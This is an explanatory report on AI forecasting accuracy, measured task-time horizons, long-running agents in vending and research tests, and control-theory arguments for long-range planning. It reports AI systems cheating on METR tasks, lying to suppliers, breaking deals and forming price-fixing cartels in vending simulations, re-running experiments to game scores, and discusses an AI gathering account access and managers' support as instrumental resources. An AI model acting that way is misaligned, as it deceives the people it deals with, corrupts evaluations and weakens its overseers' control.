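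Today's AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have scored their ten-year forecasts. Testing them on old questions is difficult because a model may have learned the answers in training. Researchers are recording forecasts that they can check later. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists forecasts from three AI companies, sorted by horizon, with expert forecasts for some of the same events. It doesn't yet include accuracy scores.

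For now, the best check is whether different forecasters agree. On the question about colds in 2040, Preseen's system gave 8.8%, FutureSearch gave 7%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The AI systems evidently reason much like a good human forecaster. But all three could be wrong for the same reason, such as underestimating how fast medicine will advance.

Forecasts of AI progress suggest that this kind of shared error is common. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of a set of famous mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes) that year. AI did solve one. A good forecaster should be wrong about one in twenty such forecasts, so a single miss is not serious, but repeated misses in the same direction are a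 serious problem, especially for long-range plans, which may depend heavily on how fast technology changes.

Alexander has also rejected AI forecasts about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave such a treaty a 1% chance, and Preseen gave it 2.2%. Alexander, who supports the treaty, concluded that the question was probably unlike those the systems had forecast well. He may be right, but this is also a convenient reason to ignore bad news, and nobody has the data to settle the matter.

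### Conditional forecasts

AI systems have a weaker record on conditional questions, the kind that matter most to a planner. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on plain ones and seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question was. In November 2026, experts told Alexander that AI was probably still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but that they expected gradual improvement. The institute is preparing a new test.

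One way to separate cause from coincidence in a conditional forecast is to split it by other factors that could explain the connection. Suppose batteries have an even chance of getting cheaper next year. If they do, there is an 80% chance that the bicycle-light firm cuts its prices, and otherwise a 20% chance. An AI system gives these probabilities that the rival will cut its prices:

| | If the firm cuts its prices | If the firm does not |
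|---|---|---|
| Batteries get cheaper | 80% | 60% |
| Batteries do not get cheaper | 40% | 20% |

In each row, a price cut by the firm makes the rival 20 percentage points more likely to cut its own price. If the system ignored batteries, it would estimate the rival's chance of cutting at 72% when the firm cuts and 28% when the firm doesn't. That 44-point gap would make the firm's decision look more than twice as influential as it is.

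Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, too many for a person to forecast but manageable for an AI system. At least one company already does something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method can also fail if the system leaves out an important factor. For example, if both firms were responding to a new tax that the system had not considered, the 20-point effect could be wrong.

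The institute tests causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision, and play the game forward many times to measure the effect of that change. They can then compare AI systems' plain, conditional and causal forecasts with what happened. A game has fixed rules and far fewer possibilities than a real market, so good results would be only preliminary evidence about real-world forecasting.

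### How much better could forecasts get?

AI systems may soon stop improving at forecasting if the best human forecasters are already close to the limit of what can be predicted. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think most of the remaining error comes from chance.

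The researcher Daniel Reeves reached a similar view from a 2010 study with colleagues that compared prediction markets with simple statistical models. The markets' typical errors were only 3% smaller for sports results and 6% smaller for films' box office takings. If thousands of people betting money can barely improve on a simple formula, there may be little more that anyone could predict.

Alexander replied in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) that sports leagues try hard to make results unpredictable, for example by capping teams' spending on salaries. In the study, a model that knew only which team was playing at home improved by 0.8 percentage points when the researchers added the teams' win-loss records. The market gained only another 0.4 points, but that was half the benefit of knowing how good the teams were. The film model was also hard to beat because it already included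 the number of screens and how often people had searched for the film online.

Reeves and colleagues had anticipated the point about evenly matched teams by looking separately at games between winning and losing teams. In those games, the error was 13.0 points for one leading market and 13.5 for the simple model, so the market's advantage was still small. Alexander answers that geopolitics is more predictable than sport. On Metaculus questions, professional forecasters' Brier scores are 0.13 better than the base rate's, compared with 0.04 for the markets on sports.

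The small gap in Reeves's study is weak evidence of a limit on forecasting accuracy. A market and a simple formula can have similar errors because both lack the same information, which a better forecaster might find.

Alexander made three rough guesses at how good forecasting could get, on a scale where the average person scores 0, the best AI system about 30, professionals about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. He got the first, 56, by assuming that the best possible AI would improve on the best people by as much as markets improved on Reeves's simple models. He based the second, 65, on the lead that Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally good forecasters, has over ordinary superforecasters. He based the third, 85, on chess, where the best programs can give up the equivalent of 2.4 pawns and still match the best people.

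Alexander estimates that if a market gives a 50% chance to an event that later happens, an AI system at these limits would give it 54%, 56% or 62% on average. These average gains are only 4 to 12 points, but the gains can differ greatly between questions. The last column of the table shows one way a well-calibrated system could produce each average, by dividing questions that the market puts at 50% into two equal groups.

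| Basis for the guess | Score | Average forecast for events that happen | Forecasts for the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets against simple models | 56 | 54% | 64% and 36% |
| Samotsvety against superforecasters | 65 | 56% | 67% and 33% |
| Chess programs against people | 85 | 62% | 75% and 25% |

In the first row, 64% of the events that happen come from the first group and 36% from the second, so the average forecast for them is 0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36%, or about 54%. If the bicycle-light firm had 100 possible deals that a market gave a 50% chance of success, this system could pick out 50 that would succeed 64% of the time. At the highest limit, the success rate would be 75%.

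Alexander says that the estimates involve a lot of guesswork, some of it by AI, and gives about a 70% chance that AI will come to forecast far better than the best people. The trend over the next year or two should be a good test, at least for the kinds of question on Metaculus.

Greater intelligence may improve forecasts more on some questions about events decades away than on many that are settled within a few months. Alexander's example is whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. Chance may affect the answer less than it affects a football game, and someone who truly understood both AI and economics might predict it with confidence.

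## How long a plan can AI systems carry out?

By late 2026, the best AI systems could complete many software tasks that would take a skilled person about a working week, as long as a computer could check the result. They did much worse on open-ended projects of similar length. Nobody has a good measure of how far ahead these systems plan when they make choices.

### Three ways to measure length

People often confuse how long a task would take a person, how long the AI system runs, and how far ahead it plans. A system can score high on one measure and low on another, as these invented jobs at the bicycle-light firm show.

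| Job | Time a person would take | Time the system runs | How far ahead its choices look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer customers' emails for a year | 5 minutes each | 1 year | One reply |
| Rewrite the stock-control software | 30 hours | 3 hours | The end of the task |
| Advise on whether to build a factory | 2 weeks | 10 minutes | 10 years |

The email system runs all year without planning. The factory adviser compares outcomes ten years away, but it finishes its analysis in a morning and never has to carry out the plan.

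The best-known figures come from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, updates as new models appear. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a system can complete with a given reliability. It measures the difficulty of the task rather than how long the system works, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also requires a task to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel.

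Running time is easier to count but less informative, because it doesn't measure whether the agents succeeded. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results, which has the form

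chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The quantity h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve gives the agent an even chance.

Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 1. The agent then has a 20% chance of completing a 48-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a 3-hour one. Its chance reaches 99% only when tasks are about 7 minutes or shorter. A long plan with many stages needs a success rate close to 99% at each stage, unless the agent can recover from failures. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

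Tasks of similar length also differ in ways the curve doesn't show. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The latest time horizons

In 2026, AI systems' time horizons grew too long for METR's tasks to measure precisely. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The record was then about 5 hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that its successor, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that were long enough. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according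 to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with that set.

Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 11 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust.

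In November, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the achievable length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that rate continued, that length would grow from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year in about 20 months.

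The growth rate of time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. A horizon estimated at 12 hours could then really be about 5 or 28 hours.

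Increasing the length of tasks that AI systems can complete by a given factor is harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI systems than 2-minute tasks, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the earlier progress less impressive, but not the progress beyond 30 minutes.

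### Checkable tasks and ordinary work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a result that a computer can score. The people timed on them for comparison start with no more background than a new employee would have. The November update also included tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

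Companies' own records show a similar gap. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models.

Ramez Naam uses these records to argue that popular forecasts of AI progress are far too high. At 80% reliability, the horizons that METR's trend implies are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured internally, and 41 times as long as Google's (Naam (2026), *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). Part of this gap arises because Naam estimates the METR horizons from the models' scores on other benchmarks. METR itself expects horizons to differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude, but Naam's criticism does apply to anyone who takes a one-week horizon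 to mean that a model can do a week of any office job.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the work of their employer, the research group Epoch AI, including designing graphics and planning research projects. The best models met about 65% of the standards Epoch sets for its staff.

### Running a business for a year

Andon Labs, an AI safety company, tests whether agents can keep a business going. In its Vending-Bench 2, which Epoch AI tracks, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of them hostile. The score is the average of five runs, and each run involves many millions of tokens.

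Early models could do each of these jobs but could not keep doing them reliably over thousands of steps. *Autonomous Organizations*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast with two members of Andon Labs, describes how Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded to falling profits by emailing the FBI about an imagined cybercrime.

By July 2026, the leading models could compete with each other for a full simulated year. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines on a busy San Francisco street and could email one another. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 also broke 11 agreements and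 lied to suppliers. Newer models do not always earn more. Claude Fable 5, for example, did poorly on the benchmark and formed price-fixing cartels in most runs, according to the news tracker Distill Intelligence.

A profitable year is good evidence that a system can stay on task, but weaker evidence that it can plan. An agent that reorders when stock runs low and watches its rivals' prices needs to plan only as far as the next delivery. The test also ends on a known date, so a ruined reputation can't hurt an agent after the last day, whereas the bicycle-light firm would still have to deal with the same suppliers in year two.

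Real shops are harder for AI agents to run. By August 2025, agents were running seven physical vending machines in company offices. They chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and people restocked the machines for a fee (Andon Labs, *Safety Report August 2025*, 2025). In the first phase of Project Vend, Andon Labs' shop experiment with Anthropic, the agent failed to make a profit because its mistakes accumulated and customers exploited its discounts. The second phase went better, but it combined a newer model with new instructions, tools and roles, so nobody can tell which of these changes helped (IntuitionLabs, *Andon Labs' Project Vend*, 2026).

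In 2026, Mona, an agent that manages a physical shop for Andon Labs, accepted a loss on one event in return for exposure, according to Distill Intelligence. This looks more like long-range planning, and is the same kind of move as selling bicycle lights cheaply to win a market. But a single case isn't enough to tell whether the agent had compared later outcomes or was repeating common business advice.

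### Finishing long games

Some of the longest unbroken runs by AI systems are in games. Claude Opus 4.7 completed *Pokémon Red* in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps over several months, according to Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). A month later, Claude Fable finished a remake, *Pokémon FireRed*, in about 50 hours, close to what a typical ten-year-old would need.

Opus 4.7 must have recovered from many mistakes. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of permanently ruining the game, only about one run in 73,000 would last 112,000 steps. *Pokémon* makes recovery easy, because a player who loses a battle returns to a safe place and can try again. The number of steps is therefore much better evidence of persistence than of foresight.

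*Slay the Spire* is a better test of planning. Players build a deck of cards as they climb a tower. A card that helps now may weaken the deck for the final fight, and one death ends the run. In August, Planned Obsolescence described a project whose agents won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels higher, even with software designed for the game. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by October the best models were winning over 90% of runs at the lowest difficulty, after struggling to win at all six months earlier. The two projects used different software, so only the six-month comparison is a fair measure of progress.

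Even a modest real project involves more independent people than any game. In January, Cotra gave AI systems about a 20% chance of being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests by the end of the year. In August she thought this was still far off, and expected their poor reliability and judgement to cause particular trouble in a project of that size. She knew of no clear example of an AI system organising even a child's birthday party from start to finish.

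### Six days of open-ended research

Researchers have let agents work for days without telling them what to do next. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and access to the open web. The researchers behind the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

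They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, but not because of the engineering. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments almost without help. This went better than most colleagues had predicted: 9 of the 11 who answered a question about it in advance had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

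The agents failed at managing the project. Each began with its most ambitious idea, tested it on too little data and dropped it within ten hours. Neither changed direction fundamentally after that. The AI reviewers they asked for criticism found many of the faults that the human experts later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both used less than half of their budget for model use. They exceeded the conference's page limit, despite explicit instructions. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had nearly all the same problems.

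Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI system had written them. But the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance either, so grader bias probably doesn't explain the result.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. In the published method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave each system 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the published method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch accounted for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

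Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get higher scores by luck. In its notes, Fable 5 described the purpose as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model).

Claude Fable 5.1 had the right idea but did not solve the problem. It had probably seen the human method in its training data and tried to rebuild it, but gave up after several bad results. Like the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied, it abandoned a promising direction too early. An agent that keeps doing this will struggle to carry out a long plan even if it forecasts well, because most long plans include stretches when nothing seems to work.

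### Does quick checking explain the mathematics result?

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, seems to contradict this. About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Problems, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). They proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. If every agent worked the whole time, their combined running time was about 100 years. Nobody can place the result on METR's scale, because no person had completed the task.

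The length of a plan matters much less when a computer can check each step, as it can in a formal proof, because errors don't accumulate. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps and an agent gets each one right half the time. Without checks, its chance of a fully correct proof is 0.5¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 10³⁰. If a computer rejects every wrong step at once and the agent tries again, it needs only about 200 attempts in total.

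AI agents also do better at AI research when results can be checked quickly. Anthropic asked agents to find ways for a weak model to train a stronger one. Each training run took less than two hours, and the agents could submit their methods for automatic scoring as often as they liked. On one dataset, they closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the stronger model's best, compared with 23% for the best human attempt, according to *AI Agents Beat Humans on Weak-to-Strong Research*. The human attempts only tuned existing methods, so the comparison somewhat overstates the agents' advantage.

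Epoch's test also had a score, but the agents still failed. The score was slow to obtain, and it was partly random, so an agent could raise it by repeating a useless experiment. A proof checker is fast and almost impossible to fool, but few goals outside mathematics and software have a similar check. The bicycle-light firm, for example, can quickly check this month's sales, but not whether this month's prices will make it the market leader in ten years.

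Checking also doesn't show an agent which direction to take, since correct steps can lead nowhere. To find a direction, OpenAI had thousands of agents that could try different routes at once. People may also have supplied some of the direction. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and a colleague. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

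Quick checking is therefore a good explanation of how the agents kept a very long argument correct, but a weaker one of how they found it. The mathematics run also used a far larger team than either research test. An experiment that gave the same agents the same budget, with and without a fast checker, would help separate the effect of checking from that of team size.

### Look-ahead inside networks

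None of these results measures how far ahead a system looks when it makes a choice. Researchers can sometimes find out by examining the numbers inside a neural network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the part of Leela Chess Zero that proposes a move without searching through continuations. Altering what the network had computed about a single square had an unusually large effect on its current move if that square would matter later in the best line of play. In positions with one clearly best line, a simple program could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal numbers with 92% accuracy.

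*Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that the same network handles information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, though this varies greatly between positions. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found plans inside a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle *Sokoban*. Editing that internal plan changed the network's later moves to match. The network learned to plan during training, without a built-in planner, because planning helped it win.

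Language models plan ahead too, at least over short stretches. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, it activated an internal representation of "rabbit", the word that would end the line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit".

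These experiments found look-ahead of a few moves or about one line of verse. Plans for days or years would more likely appear in the text that an agent writes for itself, such as its reasoning, notes and schedules. These plans are easier to read, but the agent may not follow them. One agent in the study by Kirgis and colleagues scheduled 42 hours of exploration before choosing a method, but chose one after five hours.

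## Can an AI reach a distant goal without accurate long-range forecasts?

An AI system can often reach a distant goal without foreseeing how it will get there, as long as it can notice its errors and correct them in time. A driver crossing a continent can't predict the traffic on the third day, and only needs to see far enough ahead to brake. This is the main reply to arguments that the world is too unpredictable for long-range plans. It is strong where results arrive quickly and mistakes do little damage, but weaker where a plan depends on irreversible steps, secrecy or outwitting opponents.

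### How correction keeps errors small

Suppose the bicycle-light firm wants to keep 10,000 lights in its warehouse. Each week, sales differ from the forecast by a random amount of typical size σ (the standard deviation). If the firm fixes its production for two years, these errors accumulate. Some cancel out, so after 100 weeks the stock is typically off by √100 × σ, or 10σ. If the firm adjusts production every week to make up for the last error, the stock is typically off by only σ, even after 1,000 weeks.

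Correction matters far more in an unstable system, where errors grow by themselves. A false rumour that the lights catch fire might double its reach every week until the firm answers it. If errors double each step and a new shock of size σ arrives each step, immediate correction still holds the error at σ. But if the firm acts on information that is five weeks old, it has six shocks it hasn't yet dealt with. The newest has its original size, and the others have grown to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 times theirs. The typical error is then

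σ × √(1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024) ≈ 37σ

| Age of the information | Typical error if errors persist without growing | Typical error if errors double each step |
|---|---|---|
| Up to date | 1σ | 1σ |
| 1 step | 1.4σ | 2.2σ |
| 5 steps | 2.4σ | 37σ |
| 10 steps | 3.3σ | 1,182σ |
| No correction for 100 steps | 10σ | about 7 × 10²⁹σ |

### Forecasts only have to cover the delay

*Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024) gives a similar result for the worst case. If each shock has a size of at most 1 and errors grow by a factor of a each step, the smallest worst-case error that any controller can guarantee is

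1 + a + a² + … + a^(T−1)

plus a term for limits on communication. T is the delay before a correction takes effect, minus any advance warning of the shock. With doubling errors and T = 6, the sum is 63. With six steps of warning, T falls to zero and the sum disappears. A firm that could forecast each shock six weeks ahead would remove all the error caused by delay, whether its goal was one year away or a hundred. Forecasts therefore have to cover the delay before correction, not the whole distance to the goal.

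When errors don't grow, the sum is T, so the worst error rises only in proportion to the delay. In *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures*, Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019) used this version to study mountain biking. Volunteers steered along a winding trail on a screen while a motor jolted the wheel to imitate bumps. They could see the turns coming, but not the bumps. The theory is that slow, accurate planning handles the turns while fast, rough reflexes handle the bumps. As the theory predicts, the error with both turns and bumps was about equal to the separate errors added together, although the match from moment to moment was only moderate.

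Intelligence can't fully make up for a delay. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, studied how people balance a stick on one hand. Errors in what a person sees cause errors in the stick's position that are, in the worst case, at least e^(τp) times as large, where τ is the person's reaction delay and p measures how fast the stick falls. For a typical delay of 0.3 seconds, this factor is about 2.6 for a 1.5-metre stick and about 20 for a 15-centimetre one. No strategy for moving the hand can get below this limit, but a person could lower it by reacting faster or picking a longer stick.

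### What a planner needs besides feedback

These calculations assume that the planner can observe its errors and act strongly enough to correct them. Suppose errors double each step and the planner can shift the system by at most 10σ per step. That is enough if it corrects errors immediately. But if its information is five steps old, the typical error is already 37σ and will grow to 74σ by the next step, which is more than the planner can correct.

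The planner also has to send instructions fast enough to correct errors. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* includes a proof that a controller that can send only R bits per step can't contain errors that grow by a factor of 2ᴿ or more each step. An AI system limited to one yes-or-no instruction a week could therefore never contain errors that doubled every week, however well it understood the problem.

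Weather control shows how feedback can help and why a planner also needs enough influence over the system. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, but only if they adjust their actions every day as new uncertainties grow. If errors double every two days, they grow by only about 41% between daily corrections. But cloud seeding has a limited effect, so someone who saw a hurricane coming still couldn't stop it.

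Planners can also choose situations where errors grow slowly, as a pinball player does by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table. The bicycle-light firm could sign a five-year battery contract instead of buying at each month's market price. It might pay more on average, but it wouldn't have to forecast battery prices over those five years.

In *Long-Horizon Planning with Predictable Skills*, Gürtler and Martius (2025) apply a similar idea to AI agents. Their agent learns self-correcting skills with predictable results and plans using those skills. The bicycle-light system could likewise plan to "win back this customer" without predicting each email, if it could reliably adapt to the replies.

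Finally, the planner needs a way to identify progress. A thermostat has a target temperature, but a firm that wants to lead its market in ten years has no obvious target for this month's prices. Singh's planner replanned regularly in the two-room experiment, but it often failed to reach distant goals until it had a better estimate of how far away they were.

### Model predictive control

Engineers have used replanning for decades in a method called model predictive control. At each step, the controller measures the current situation, predicts the results of possible action sequences over a limited horizon, and picks the best sequence. It carries out only the first action, then repeats the process. The bicycle-light system might plan four quarters ahead, act for one quarter, and then make a new four-quarter plan.

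*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, explains that discarding most of each plan lets the controller use new measurements in its decisions. The alternative, working out the best response to every situation over an unlimited future, is usually too hard to compute.

Model predictive control can also work for systems much larger than a robot. *Dynamic Energy Management* (2019) uses it to schedule flows of electricity, with new forecasts in each period so that the schedule can tolerate errors in the old ones. *Optimal Control of Pandemic Dynamics via Model Predictive Control* (2026) applies it to a model of an epidemic, where the controller keeps adjusting how open the economy is. A policy fixed on the first day would get further from the best one as the epidemic developed.

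Under some conditions, an AI can reach a distant goal using only short forecasts. In *The Power of Predictions in Online Control*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2020) compared model predictive control with an ideal planner that knows every future shock. They proved that for a task of T steps, the controller needs forecasts of only about log T steps ahead to keep its total shortfall against that planner below a fixed limit, because the value of each further step of forecast falls exponentially.

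Suppose a controller that predicts k steps ahead loses 0.5ᵏ points per step compared with the ideal planner. To lose less than one point in total, it has to predict 6 steps ahead on a task of 40 steps and 12 on a task of 4,000. The second task is a hundred times as long but needs a horizon only twice as long.

Errors in distant forecasts may also do little harm. Zhang, Li and Li (2021), in *On the Regret Analysis of Online LQR Control with Predictions*, proved a limit on the controller's losses in which the effect of a forecast error shrinks exponentially with distance into the future. Even so, a medium horizon can again be best. *Empirical Study of Dynamic Regret in Online Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports that, in simulations with poor forecasts, a horizon of 20 steps gave better results than horizons of 10 or 30 to 100 steps.

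These results are good evidence that an AI can reach a distant goal without distant forecasts, but they apply to much simpler systems than a market. Yu and colleagues assume that effects are proportional to their causes, that the controller knows the rules of the system, and that its short forecasts are exact. Their controller also scores the state at the end of each short plan with a formula that stands in for all later costs. Engineers can calculate a good formula for such a simple system, but nobody has one for the value of a bicycle-light firm's position a year from now, so an efficient short plan could still leave the firm in a bad position.

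Replanning alone doesn't guarantee success, even in robotics. Success also depends on sensing, the quality of predictions, computing time and enough power to act, according to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026). An AI agent also has to use the feedback it gets. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested received accurate criticism of their papers, but mostly responded by adding caveats.

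### Planning from slow processes to fast ones

Vanessa Kosoy replied to Barak that a planner can start from slow processes and work back to fast ones, which suggests how an AI system could know which short-term results to aim for. Kosoy's example is a trip to Paris. The traveller first books a hotel and tickets, which involves finding a flight on a website, which involves moving a finger to the right key. The traveller can do this without planning how to walk down the escalator at the airport.

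In Kosoy's proposed mathematical version, what happens on the short timescale acts as a control on the long one. The planner works out which pattern of fast behaviour would best influence the slow process, and makes that pattern the goal of the fast plan. Kosoy points out that instrumental goals arise in a similar way. For example, a traveller wants a ticket only because it helps with the trip.

Planning in outline first and in detail later can greatly reduce the number of plans to compare. If the bicycle-light firm considers five options every quarter for ten years, it has about 9 × 10²⁷ possible sequences of decisions. Suppose it instead divides the decade into three stages and considers five broad strategies for each, which gives 125 outlines. It picks one outline and then compares the 625 detailed sequences for the coming year, for a total of 750 comparisons. It can plan the details of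 later years when they arrive. This shortcut might miss the best plan, and it works only if the firm can judge an outline without its details.

*Faster Reinforcement Learning by Freezing Slow States* (2023) describes an algorithm that similarly separates slow variables from fast ones. It holds the slow variables fixed while it plans for the fast ones, then updates the slow ones at intervals. Ignoring changes in the slow variables altogether would also simplify planning, but it can lead to much worse decisions.

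Robots often combine a slow planner with a fast controller. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* includes an experiment in which a four-legged robot walked across stepping stones. When both the planner and the controller enforced the rule against missing a stone, the robot made no mistakes in 140 steps. It failed five times when only the fast controller enforced the rule, and six times when only the planner did. The numbers are small, but they suggest that looking ahead and reacting quickly each prevent some errors that the other doesn't.

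Kosoy's method still needs forecasts of the slow processes. If cities stopped building cycle lanes in year four, the firm's outline might be wrong even if the firm had carried out every detail perfectly. But slow processes are often easier to forecast, and the firm would have time to notice the change.

### Money, access and allies as a hedge

A planner that can't predict the future has a reason to gather resources that would be useful in many possible futures. Money, access and allies, the usual examples of instrumental goals, let a planner postpone decisions until it knows more.

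Suppose four new types of battery are equally likely to take over the market, and the bicycle-light firm can afford one factory. A factory for the winning type would be worth 100 points if the firm built it now, and one for any other type would be worth nothing. If the firm waits two years, everyone will know which type won, but a factory for that type will be worth only 80 points.

| Chance of picking the winner now | Expected value of building now | Expected value of waiting |
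|---|---|---|
| 25% (a guess) | 25 | 80 |
| 70% | 70 | 80 |
| 90% | 90 | 80 |

The firm gains 55 points by keeping its money if it can only guess which battery will win, and 10 points if it forecasts fairly well. If its forecasts are excellent, it should build at once. Poor forecasting can therefore make flexible resources more attractive, and the firm needs little foresight to see that money will be useful whichever battery wins.

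The same reasoning might lead an AI system to seek access to more of the firm's accounts, or support from the firm's managers, before it had a plan for using them. People could find this behavior hard to interpret, because a system with harmless goals might seek the same things.

Keeping options open is not always best, however. If a factory built later were worth only 20 points, even a firm that could only guess should build now. A system that asked for control of every account might also alarm its owners, so asking would help only if they didn't respond by restricting it. And a system with a modest goal may soon have all the resources it needs. The argument explains why resources are widely useful, but not how much of them a system would seek or what it would risk to get them.

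### Bismarck's improvisation

Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian statesman who unified Germany, pursued a distant aim while changing his methods as events required. The historian Jonathan Steinberg, in *How Did Bismarck Do It?*, describes a London reception in June 1862 at which Bismarck, not yet head of the Prussian government, told the future British prime minister Benjamin Disraeli and other guests exactly what he had in mind. The unified German state was founded eight and a half years later, in January 1871.

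Bismarck did not follow a fixed plan during those years. After taking office in 1862, he tried to broker a compromise between the king and parliament, but the chief of the king's military cabinet blocked it. According to an essay in the London Review of Books, Bismarck immediately switched to open confrontation. He pushed through the military reforms, collected taxes without parliament's approval, and worked to remove every rival for the king's confidence. That confidence was an instrumental goal, since he would need it whatever he did next. Within two years he had led Prussia into a war with Denmark.

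Bismarck was also used to considering several options at once. According to Henry A. Kissinger's *Otto von Bismarck, Master Statesman*, he gave his king three during the Crimean War of the 1850s: an alliance with Russia, an alliance with France, or a sharp change in domestic policy.

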